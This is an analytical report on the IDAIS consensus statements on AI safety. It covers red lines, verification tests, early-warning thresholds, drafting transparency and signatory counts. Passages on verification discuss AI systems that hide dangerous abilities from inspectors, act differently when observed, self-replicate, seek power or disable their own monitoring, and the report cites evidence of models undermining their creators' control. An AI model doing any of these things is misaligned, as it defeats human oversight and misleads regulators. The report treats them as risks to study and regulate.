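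If the agent succeeds in the first version, the inspector has learned that it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret. If the agent makes 100 independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^100, which drops below 5% only once *p* reaches about 3%. A model that succeeds once in every 35 attempts would therefore have about a one in 20 chance of passing the inspection. If its operator then ran it 10,000 times under the same conditions, it would make nearly 300 copies. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, but only for the conditions the inspector tested. A new tool or further training might later give the model an ability it lacked during the inspection.

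The inspector also has to decide what counts as the "system". A developer may keep the parameters where the model can't reach them, so that it can't copy itself even though it knows how. Testing the model together with these defences is reasonable if it runs only on the developer's servers, but not if it is an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run it without the defences. A model might therefore comply with the red line only until its developer publishes the parameters.

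Access is a further obstacle, because the most realistic test puts the developer's most valuable file on the inspector's network. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University security centre, Dong says it is scientists' job to work out how to check models without exposing their parameters or trade secrets. To test for replication, the inspector could use a dummy file of the same size, but would then not learn whether the copy would run. Dong also calls it naive to think that verification can take all the politics out of technology. Deciding where to place red lines, for example, is still political.

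The same red line covers a system that builds a successor, but here an inspector would mostly have to judge what people did. If a model writes the training code for the next model and an engineer reads and approves it, a person has approved and helped. The developer has formally complied even if the engineer did not understand the code. The Beijing text does not specify how much human assistance is enough.

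The cyberattack line is probably the easiest of the remaining lines to inspect. An inspector could build a replica of a company's network and see whether the system gets from the public internet to the payment records without help. No real money would be at stake, so the inspector would have to estimate the losses, and someone would have to decide how large a "serious" loss is, but these are ordinary problems for a regulator.

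To test whether an AI system helps people design weapons, researchers can give one group the system and another only the internet, then compare their work. They can't safely ask either group to design a real weapon, so they use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results carry over. In 2025, three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors may get inconclusive results like these more often than any other kind.

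The ban on power seeking cannot be tested as written because of the word "unduly". An agent that rents extra computers to finish a job has increased its resources, but whether it did so unduly depends on what its user allowed. An inspector could check for specific acts, such as an agent giving itself permissions that nobody granted, but the signatories would first have to list them.

The red line on deception is the most troublesome to test because the system might also deceive the regulator. A model that hides a dangerous ability can produce the same test results as one that lacks it. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies, for example by comparing how a model performs when it appears to be observed and when it doesn't. But any deception they catch has failed to mislead them, while the red line concerns systems that consistently succeed. Passing this test would therefore be weak evidence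 of compliance, and because the other tests assume the model isn't hiding anything, doubts about deception weaken their results too.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried something like this. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed red lines or early-warning indicators, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. These correspond to four of the five Beijing lines. The fifth, power seeking, is not a separate category, which is unsurprising given how hard it is to define. The laboratory's report shows that such tests can be attempted, but they aren't the independent inspection the signatories had in mind, because the laboratory also develops models.

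### Warning before the line

In Venice in September 2024, the signatories proposed early-warning thresholds to warn regulators before a system crosses a red line. The thresholds are levels of capability at which a model may be approaching one, and developers whose models exceed them would face stricter rules.

The title of the Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), repeats a phrase from the Oxford statement. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped fund it, so each country is tempted to leave the funding to others. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to stop AI systems deceiving their operators, Americans would benefit too. The signatories concluded that governments should cooperate on safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities, and they made three proposals.

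The first was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, and would draw up a global contingency plan. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

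The second proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, is the most detailed procedure in the early statements. A developer first tests whether its model exceeds an early-warning threshold. If it doesn't, only limited testing is necessary. If it does, the developer must write a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. Auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in a setting the safety case did not cover.

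Suppose a model passes an early-warning threshold for hacking because it can break into a poorly defended test network. Its developer might argue in the safety case that the model will run only behind a monitor that blocks attacks. If the monitor later stopped working, an assumption behind the safety case would no longer hold, and the model should shut down. This rule is much narrower than the Oxford statement's, under which crossing a red line meant terminating every copy, but engineers could build a system that follows it.

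The framework could in practice pause the release of the most advanced AI systems, although the signatories did not call it a pause. They wrote that scientists had not yet developed the science needed to control and safeguard very advanced AI, and they wanted developers of such systems to provide a high-confidence argument that the systems were safe. If they were right on both points, no developer could currently make an adequate argument for the most advanced systems, and the framework would stop their release until the science improved.

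Their third proposal was for research on verification, meaning ways to check safety claims without having to trust the company or state that makes them. Global funds would pay for the research and should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, a goal that replaced the one-third target. The researchers would first help states check what developers told them. They might later help states check each other, a problem that had held up agreement on underground nuclear tests.

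Gardels called the Venice agreement the group's most substantive up to then. He was writing in a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting, but the agreement's text supports his view. The red lines set in Beijing specified what developers' systems must not do, and the Venice framework added a procedure for checking whether systems crossed them.

### Evidence of deception

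The Shanghai statement of July 2025 warned that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and its signatories presented examples and case studies, according to IDAIS. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, thought much of it echoed earlier ones but noted that previous signatories had mostly described the risks as lying in the future.

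"Propensity" matters here because a system can be capable of harm without being inclined to cause it, just as a locksmith could burgle a house but usually has no inclination to. If AI systems are also inclined to resist control, withholding permission may not be enough. But a model that deceives its operators in a test designed to tempt it may seldom do so in ordinary use, so the examples justify more testing but don't show how common the behaviour is.

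The signatories asked for three things. Developers should have to evaluate their models rigorously, let testers try to make them misbehave (red-teaming) and monitor them before and after release. The international community should agree on verifiable red lines, with a body to coordinate standards and checks. And researchers should develop "safe-by-design" systems, in which safety is built in from the start rather than added later, for example by a filter that blocks a finished model's dangerous answers.

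The red lines had changed too. In Beijing most of them concerned abilities, but the Shanghai signatories wanted lines on actions that AI must never take. Actions are easier to verify. If a line said that no system may switch off its own monitoring, an inspector could check the logs for this without having to prove what the system might be able to do. But a system may first cross such a line when it is already in use and doing damage. A ban on abilities lets a regulator intervene earlier, if someone can test for the ability. A good list would probably include both kinds of line.

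### Hackers, germs and open weights

The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in English and Chinese, is much longer and more practical than the Oxford one. The signatories asked states to recognise a common threat from people outside government who could use AI for cyberattacks or biological misuse. They thought AI was making attacks possible for less skilled people and increasing the damage a skilled attacker could do. Attacking a hospital, a power grid or a water supply had once required a well-resourced group, but the signatories expected many more people to become capable of it.

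On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that exceeded one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release while defenders fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. The signatories wanted these rules in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not say what kind of legal instrument they meant. Since governments and developers would set the thresholds together, it sounds more like a binding agreement between a state and its companies than a treaty between states, though the text allows either reading.

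Developers would let vetted security teams use a new model before everyone else, so that the team responsible for a widely used operating system, for example, could find and fix its flaws before attackers had the model. For the models most capable of cyberattacks, developers would check users' identities and watch for misuse. Governments and companies would share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and governments would help hospitals, utilities and other essential services to strengthen their systems.

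The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 these systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That is still some way from helping a novice make a weapon, which requires succeeding at every step. The proposed defences included mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. This would not depend on AI developers, and a person who had used AI to design a pathogen would still have trouble obtaining the ingredients. The signatories also proposed tiered oversight, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, in which authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models.

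The signatories did not ask for a ban on open-weight models, but they said delaying release was particularly important for these models because developers can't reverse it. They also asked developers to research and introduce filters that remove dangerous biological material from training data. A model trained without this material can't simply repeat it when someone removes the safeguards. But a user with a suitable dataset could train the model on it afterwards, which is why the signatories also asked governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen data. They expected filtering to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but did not consider it a lasting solution by itself.

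They also forecast that within a year, people with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and said that some damage was already likely. The forecast period ends in April 2027. The alert system for AI incidents that US and Chinese officials proposed in September 2026 suggests that both governments take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that unskilled attackers have gained such capabilities.

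### What lasted and what disappeared

The table follows the main demands from their early versions to later ones.

| Demand | Early version | Later version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on models | Independent audits (Oxford) | Governments' own capacity to evaluate models (London) | Persists |
| Thresholds for stricter rules | An unspecified capability level for registration (Oxford) | Early-warning levels (Venice); cyber thresholds for testing and delay (London) | More precise |
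| Response to incidents | Governments track incidents (Oxford) | Contingency plans (Venice); sharing of cyber threat indicators (London) | More precise |
| Open models | Registration of copies (Oxford) | Delayed release and filtering of training data (London) | More precise |
| Red lines | Five lines (Beijing) | Verifiable lines (Shanghai); none (London) | Drops out |
| Registration of models | Oxford, Beijing and Venice | None (London) | Drops out |
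| Spending on safety | One third of budgets (Oxford, Beijing) | "A significant fraction" (Venice); no figure (London) | Target drops out |
| Termination of every copy | Required after crossing a red line (Oxford) | Shutdown outside approved settings (Venice); none (London) | Drops out |
| New international body | Multilateral institutions (Beijing) | Body for standards and verification (Shanghai); none (London) | Drops out |

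Even the London statement is only relatively precise. Its signatories did not give a number for any capability threshold, so a developer could tell from the statement that a sufficiently capable hacking model should trigger testing, but not whether its own model was capable enough.

In London, the signatories asked each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models and to arrange cooperation with the others. This is easier to achieve than the international audits they wanted in Beijing, because no government would have to let foreigners judge its laws. But the loss of the international body matters, because the London text offers no way to settle a disagreement between American and Chinese evaluators about the same model.

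### Why London turned to misuse

In the London statement, "loss of control" appears only in the last paragraph, among the broader risks ahead, and "red line" does not appear in either English or Chinese. The signatories did not explain the change.

New evidence only partly explains the change of subject. Cyberattacks had become more urgent, but so had other dangers. About two months before the London meeting, Bengio told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The site's examples were deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise its circumstances, including that someone is testing it. These are reasons to worry about loss of control, the subject in Shanghai, so the latest findings would have given the signatories plenty to write about that as well.

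The simplest explanation is the agenda. The participants had come to discuss how to prevent large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University, just as the Shanghai participants had come to discuss deception, so we shouldn't conclude that the signatories had stopped worrying about loss of control. But the agenda doesn't explain why red lines disappeared, since the Beijing list included both autonomous cyberattacks and help with weapons.

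Red lines are probably poorly suited to preventing misuse. Under the Beijing rule, no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The London signatories wanted trusted defenders to get early access to systems with advanced hacking abilities, because repairing a flaw, like exploiting it, starts with finding it. They couldn't easily ask for both early access and the Beijing rule. A threshold with identity checks lets a developer give the same ability to a hospital's security team and withhold it from a gang, but a red line would withhold it from everyone.

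The signatories may also have asked for controls because they thought this was more likely to succeed than calling for termination. They described frontier systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such a system has come close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and may well have crossed it, depending on how much human help it needs. If the signatories had also applied the Oxford rule, they would have had to call for the termination of products already in use. This motive is an inference from the texts, and no attendee has confirmed it in the documents published with the statement.

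Misuse by private groups is also easier for Chinese and American experts to agree on, because neither government wants a terrorist to design a virus. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, likewise called for cooperation to prevent non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

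The focus on a common enemy leaves out the governments' own conduct. The Beijing line on cyberattacks applied to any system, including one that an army or intelligence agency had built. The London signatories asked governments to test models, protect infrastructure and share information about attackers, but did not ask the United States or China to limit its own use of AI for hacking. A state could follow every cyber recommendation in the London text and still develop AI that breaks into its rival's power grid.

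## How are the statements drafted, and what can an outsider check?

The statements IDAIS participants agreed on are public, as are the names of the signatories for the first four meetings. It is much harder to find out how participants reached agreement. The organisers have published short summaries of the meetings, but apparently no first drafts, record of objections, or list of people who declined an invitation or attended without signing.

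### Four conveners and a small non-profit

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio works in Montreal and Russell in Berkeley. Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. All four were still involved two and a half years after the first meeting, when they came to London in April 2026.

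Less famous people do the organising. FAR.AI ran the Oxford meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a fiscally sponsored project, meaning it operated under FAR.AI's legal status. It started to separate in the second half of 2024, and FAR.AI's profile page *Fynn Heide* dates the Forum's launch as an independent non-profit to 2025.

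Hosts and staff often sign the statements too. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, took part in the Venice meeting and signed its statement. Meaghan Tobin reported in the New York Times that the meeting took place in a building owned by the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the two partners in Shanghai. The International Dialogues on AI Safety website lists 31 signatories for Venice, of whom four worked for the Safe AI Forum and a fifth, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI. This is not improper, and their affiliations appear beside their names. But a count of signatures is a better measure of how widely scientists share a view if it leaves out the people whose job was to make the meeting succeed.

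### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, according to Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both for IDAIS. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has backed the Forum with $580,000. These sums total about $2.2 million, but some of the money probably paid for work other than IDAIS, because the Safe AI Forum also does research, runs workshops and advises other non-profits.

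Guest and colleagues recommended non-partisan funding, partly because of Pugwash's trouble over Cyrus Eaton's money. They meant foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a particularly hawkish or dovish stance on the participating countries. IDAIS's known funders probably meet that standard better than Eaton did, but all of them are Western, which a Chinese critic might notice first. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on risks from advanced AI, so it considered the subject important before the scientists met, but that isn't evidence that it influenced the text.

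The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety press page. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but a related one remains because the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, partners for the two meetings in China, both develop AI models. If they paid for rooms, meals or interpreters, they helped fund a meeting about rules for developers like themselves. No published account seems to state what the partners contributed or what any meeting cost.

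### From the first session to the signatures

The Venice meeting is the easiest to reconstruct. On the first day, the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds, verification, international governance and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models), and they based the statement on those discussions. On the second day, they presented it to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the whole group discussed how to put it into practice. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives the same order, with drafting in the first half and former heads of state in the audience for the second.

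Robinson also signed. If she arrived when the organisers' summary suggests, either she endorsed a text that others had already written, much as people sign a petition, or the text was still open to changes after the presentation.

In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also held technical sessions, produced a statement and then presented to outsiders, this time senior Chinese officials and company executives. The accounts of the Oxford and London meetings don't mention a similar presentation, although the Oxford organisers wanted to inform talks between governments.

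| Meeting | Organiser and partners | Who heard the statement at the meeting | Days from close to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Nobody named | 11 |
| Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Chinese officials and company heads | No release date in the organisers' summary |
| Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Policymakers and former heads of state | 8 |
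| Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese officials and company executives | No release date in the organisers' summary |
| London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Nobody named | At most 38 |

The figure for Venice comes from Tobin, who reported that the scientists released the statement on a Monday, which was 16 September 2024. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the text to 8 September, the last day of the meeting. That suggests the wording was final before the participants left, unless the archivists used the closing date. For London, the earliest dated copy appears to be the one Tsinghua AIR posted on 27 May 2026, but the organisers may have released the statement sooner.

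A gap of a week or more leaves time to ask an employer's permission, finish a translation or collect signatures from people who were not there, but also to change the text. The organisers have not described how they used the time.

They haven't named the author of the first draft either, but somebody probably arrived in Beijing with one already written. The participants held all their discussions and agreed on five defined red lines in one day, and a group of two dozen can edit that much text in a day but would struggle to write it from scratch. A prepared draft is even more likely for London, where the statement has twelve sets of recommendations and cites the results of controlled studies. If there was one, its author had a good deal of influence, because people in a hurry tend to argue about the sentences in front of them rather than about what the draft leaves out.

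### A guide by one of the organisers

Guest and colleagues published their guide on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement, and Heide was its third author. So the guide is closer to a description of what people near IDAIS hoped to do than to an independent standard. Guest and colleagues based their advice on earlier meetings such as Pugwash, handbooks for track two diplomacy, and their own experience, which they admitted was limited for dialogues of this kind.

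IDAIS has followed Guest and colleagues' central recommendation not to reveal who said what. They also suggested a compromise on attendance, naming some participants while stating publicly that others remained anonymous. IDAIS has followed this only in part, because it names its signatories but does not mention in its summaries whether anyone else was present. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summaries whether there were anonymous participants.

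It is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether a dialogue followed the advice on choosing participants. Guest and colleagues wanted people who understood how hard the problem was, had good connections to the groups the dialogue hoped to influence and could look beyond official positions. They also wanted a range of opinion about the rival country, so that not everyone at a meeting would be a dove. IDAIS doesn't appear to have published its invitation criteria. Outsiders can tell from names and job titles that someone is well connected, but not whether they distrust Beijing or Washington.

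The guide recommended meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has instead met twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, and Britain and Italy are American allies. Taking turns is a reasonable substitute for neutrality. Meeting in China also had an advantage over Geneva, because senior Chinese officials could come to hear the results the next day. However, a Chinese scientist may speak less freely in Beijing than in Singapore.

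The London agenda also departed from the guide. Guest and colleagues advised against dwelling on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. The London participants made cyberattacks their main subject, but avoided much of this problem by discussing only attackers outside government.

The largest difference is in the public text. Guest and colleagues recommended considering a readout, a public summary that could include questions on which participants were still uncertain or divided. IDAIS instead publishes consensus statements, which identify unsolved research problems, such as verification, but don't record disagreements among the signatories. Guest and colleagues also wanted participants to look for the truth together rather than negotiate, but people who must all sign one text within two or three days will have to bargain over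 its wording.

Guest and colleagues also listed policies that a dialogue might discuss, including licensing for the most advanced training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of large computing clusters and better monitoring of AI incidents. The Oxford signatories asked for something similar on all four points. The organisers may have supplied this content, but Guest and colleagues had taken their list from well-known proposals, and the scientists could easily have arrived at the same ideas themselves. A dated first draft that named its author would settle the question.

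### Attending and signing

A signature does not prove that someone attended in person. FAR.AI counted Geoffrey Hinton among the attendees in Venice, but Tobin reported that he took part remotely. Bengio is listed as a signatory in Shanghai, but the organisers' summary does not name him among the prominent attendees. The organisers were unlikely to leave out a Turing Award winner, so he may have signed from elsewhere.

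Attendance does not guarantee a signature either. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is missing from the published list. He may have disagreed with the text, his position may have prevented him from signing, or someone may have left him out by mistake. A mistake is plausible because the lists are not always reliable. The Venice list on the IDAIS website omits Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners, but the press page marks him as a Venice signatory.

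| Public | Not public, as far as can be found |
|---|---|
| Final texts in English and Chinese | First drafts and later changes |
| Signatories of the first four statements | Full attendance lists, including people who did not sign |
| Organisers' summaries of topics and hosts | Objections, and how the group settled them |
| Group photographs | Invitations sent and declined |
| Some grants to the Safe AI Forum | The cost of each meeting and the hosts' share |

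Tsinghua AIR's copy of the London statement has a group photograph, with the four conveners in the front row, but no list of signatories. Photographs are the closest thing to an attendance record, and a patient reader could compare the faces with the signatories' names.

Outsiders can also compare the English and Chinese versions. In English, the London signatories warned that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake. The official Chinese translation puts the money ten times lower, at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the lives ten times higher, at tens of millions. This is an easy slip to make because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands. The versions also differ in tone where the English calls some damage from cyberattacks "now likely" and the Chinese describes it as hard to avoid. Neither difference changes a recommendation, but Chinese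 officials who rely on the translation are reading a slightly different statement.

### What privacy makes possible

Suppose a researcher at a Chinese company thinks the company's own tests would miss a deceptive model. Saying so in public could embarrass the employer and please its foreign rivals. In a closed meeting, the researcher can say it and an American with the same worry can admit it, so both learn something that neither would have put in writing.

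Privacy also makes it easier for scientists to change their minds, because they will look inconsistent if they accept a proposal they have attacked in newspapers. Guest and colleagues add that an idea may survive longer if nobody outside knows its source. A proposal for inspecting data centres would get a more patient hearing in Beijing if it were not attributed to an American company.

These benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is that people who run such meetings believe in them, as the Pugwash committee did. Organisers are judging a practice they chose, and nobody can rerun a meeting in public to see what participants would have kept to themselves.

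Guest and colleagues thought it neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' identities from governments, and a participant with official connections may report back despite the Chatham House Rule. Confidentiality therefore protects scientists from journalists, colleagues and the public much better than from their own state. This makes closed meetings less helpful to a Chinese scientist whose main worry is the state than the usual argument for them assumes.

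### What a hidden objection costs

An outsider can't tell from a published list of 31 names whether everyone who attended signed. If 45 people attended, almost a third did not sign, and a minister deciding whether to act on the statement would want to know why.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argue that a scientific group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a serious minority improves that discussion. Insisting on unanimity encourages groups to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore would prefer "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a position stand as the group's own even if some still doubt it, and report honestly how far they agree. When dissenters say that the group heard their case, even though they still think the position is wrong,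 outsiders gain a reason for confidence that a unanimous statement can't give them.

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues raised a different problem in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), about the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's 2007 reports projected that sea level would rise roughly 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would begin to flow much faster, because scientists understood this too poorly to agree on a number. Someone who read only the range could easily have missed the most dangerous possibility. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to give such disputed extremes more attention.

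IDAIS is vulnerable to both problems. Its participants choose what to include, and a claim that half of them think urgent and half think speculative is likely to be dropped or made vague. The Beijing ban on systems that "unduly" increase their power may be an example. Perhaps the participants thought the word was precise enough, or perhaps it was the only one everybody would sign. A regulator writing a test would benefit from knowing which, because an oversight is easier to fix than a disagreement. The London text no longer includes red lines, and this is hard to interpret for the same reason.

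The objection is weaker against the claim that the signatories themselves hold a view. A statement can still show that Yao and Hinton are both worried, even if many others privately disagreed and did not sign. The objection matters when someone uses a statement as evidence of what scientists in general think, or of what an open-minded expert would conclude after hearing the arguments.

Bengio has shown that scientists can disclose disagreement without much damage. When the first International AI Safety Report appeared, he said its roughly 100 experts did not all agree on what to expect from AI, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). One of the field's largest disputes was over when AI would surpass human abilities across many tasks and what would follow. He did not name any of the experts who disagreed, and governments went on to support a second edition.

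### Reporters at Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar Conference on recombinant DNA suggests that scientists can be frank in front of reporters. Like the scientists in the AI dialogues, its participants recommended limits on their own field, but they did so with journalists present. They discussed practical safeguards, such as modified organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory, and reached agreement. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted recommendations from their summary statement.

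Berg thought the reporters kept the guidelines from looking like rules imposed in secret, but he was an organiser looking back on his own success, and nobody knows how the public would have received the same guidelines from a closed conference. Guest and colleagues suspected that candour usually matters more, but thought that an organiser who especially needed wide legitimacy should consider letting reporters attend, as Berg did.

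IDAIS arguably needs it. Its signatories want laws that would bind companies and affect people who had no say in the text, which is the situation that worried Berg. But Asilomar was not a meeting of rivals. An American biologist who said something unpopular in front of a reporter there risked brief embarrassment, whereas a Chinese scientist who criticised Chinese policy in front of one could risk a career. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on restrictions while outsiders watch, but not that Chinese and American scientists could do so now. Admitting reporters to every IDAIS session would probably be a mistake.

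### Disclosures that would cost little candour

The Safe AI Forum could publish many of the missing facts without revealing what anyone said. For each meeting, it could report how many people it invited, how many came, how many took part remotely and how many signed. Separate figures for China and the West would let readers notice if one side's scientists had become more reluctant. The forum could also publish its criteria for invitations and each host's contribution in money or services.

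Disclosing where the text came from would be nearly as harmless. Each statement could include one sentence on whether the group started from a prepared draft, whether the organisers or the participants wrote it, and whether anything changed after the last session, and another on which language version is authoritative.

Disagreements need more care, but a short paragraph could list the questions that still divided the participants, without giving names or the number on each side. Participants would have to approve it with the rest of the statement, so nobody would have to reveal more than they wished. Some objections would still be easy to trace. If only one participant ran a company that publishes open-weight models, readers would soon work out who had objected to limits on those models, so the group would have to omit the objection or describe it more generally.

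Naming the people who declined to sign would give scientists a reason to stay away, since anyone who doubted the text would have to either sign it anyway or explain their refusal to their employer or government. It would be better to let an observer attend the drafting, on condition that they name nobody, and report afterwards on whether objections got a fair hearing. Participants would have to trust one more person, but readers would get an account from someone who had neither organised the meeting nor signed the statement.

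## Who signed, and who was not in the room?

The first four IDAIS statements have 106 signatures from 58 people. Five of the 58 worked for the organisers. Twenty-five of the other 53 were based in China, and none of the 53 was listed with an institution in India, Africa or Latin America.

### Counting the names

IDAIS lists 19 signatories for Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. The Oxford figure is the most reliable because the Center for Human-Compatible AI published the same 19 names with the statement, and ITU also cites them.

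The press page of the International Dialogues on AI Safety gives slightly higher totals of 20, 25 and 33 for the first three meetings. It adds Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum to Oxford and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to Venice. McGurk is not on the original Oxford list, so the press page is probably wrong about that meeting. It is probably right about Zhang, because Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reports that he was in Venice. It is unclear whether Song should be counted, so the true Venice total is 32 or 33.

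There is no comparable count for London. Tsinghua University names only the four conveners as signatories in its text and shows the full list as an image.

Tsinghua AIR wrote in Chinese that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Oxford dialogue and that some of them signed the statement. If all 19 signatories attended, at least two attendees did not sign.

The table sorts the people on the published lists by the country of their institution at the time. The IDAIS website shows some people's newer jobs beside older statements. Gillian Hadfield, for example, was still at the University of Toronto when she signed in Oxford and Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has no institution listed, but the table counts her as Chinese.

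| Meeting | Total | China | US | Canada | UK | Elsewhere | Not stated | Organisers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Venice | 31 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The share of signatories based in China depended on where the meeting was held. It was about half at the two meetings in China, but only a fifth in Oxford and a third in Venice. A reader who knows only the Oxford statement would underestimate how many Chinese experts signed later ones.

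### Thirteen technical researchers each time

Sorting people by role takes more judgment. The next table gives each person one role and counts academics who also work for an AI developer as company people. "Governance and policy" includes think tanks, standards bodies and three people whose jobs IDAIS does not list.

| Meeting | Technical researchers | Governance and policy | Past or present officials | Company people | Organisers' staff |
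|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Venice | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Shanghai | 13 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The number of technical researchers is always 13, but this is partly a coincidence, and adding Zhang and Song would make it 15 for Venice. Still, almost all the growth since Oxford has come from other groups, and the technical share fell from 68% to 41%. The organisers' usual description, "leading AI scientists", therefore fits the later lists less well than the first. The shift isn't a defect, since most of the recommendations concern law and regulation, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

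The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, issued by Britain's national academies in 2023, called for engineering, the humanities, and the social and medical sciences to work together on AI. IDAIS has included scholars of law, public policy and international relations, but its first four signatory lists show no one with a post in biology or medicine. The Beijing signatories still set a red line against AI helping with biological weapons. Computer scientists can measure how accurately a model answers questions about viruses, but a virologist could better judge how much those answers would help someone in a laboratory.

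### Regulars and organisers

Seven people signed all four statements, if Zhang signed in Venice. They are the four conveners, Hadfield, and organisers Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. Thirty people signed only one statement. The proportion of returning signatories has grown, from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 16 of 31 in Venice and 21 of 32 in Shanghai.

Returning participants can build on earlier conversations, but they also make each new statement weaker as new evidence. Two-thirds of the Shanghai signatories, for example, had already signed a similar warning.

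Leaving out the staff of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI removes few signatories, and between 84% and 92% of each list remains. Also leaving out people from the partner institutions lowers the shares to 84% for Oxford, 79% for Beijing, 81% for Venice and 72% for Shanghai. These people include Stuart Russell, who founded one of the Oxford partners. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed in Beijing, the president of the Berggruen Institute signed in Venice, and five people from the two host institutes signed in Shanghai.

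This stricter count excludes some people who should be included, such as Andrew Yao, who is left out because he heads a Shanghai host organization but would belong on any such list. It is fairer to exclude junior staff of the Safe AI Forum, who might not have been asked to sign if they had worked elsewhere.

### One Western developer

Five people from companies that build frontier AI have signed:

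- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (Beijing)
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance (Beijing)
- Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (Venice)
- Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun (Shanghai)
- Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic (Venice and Shanghai)

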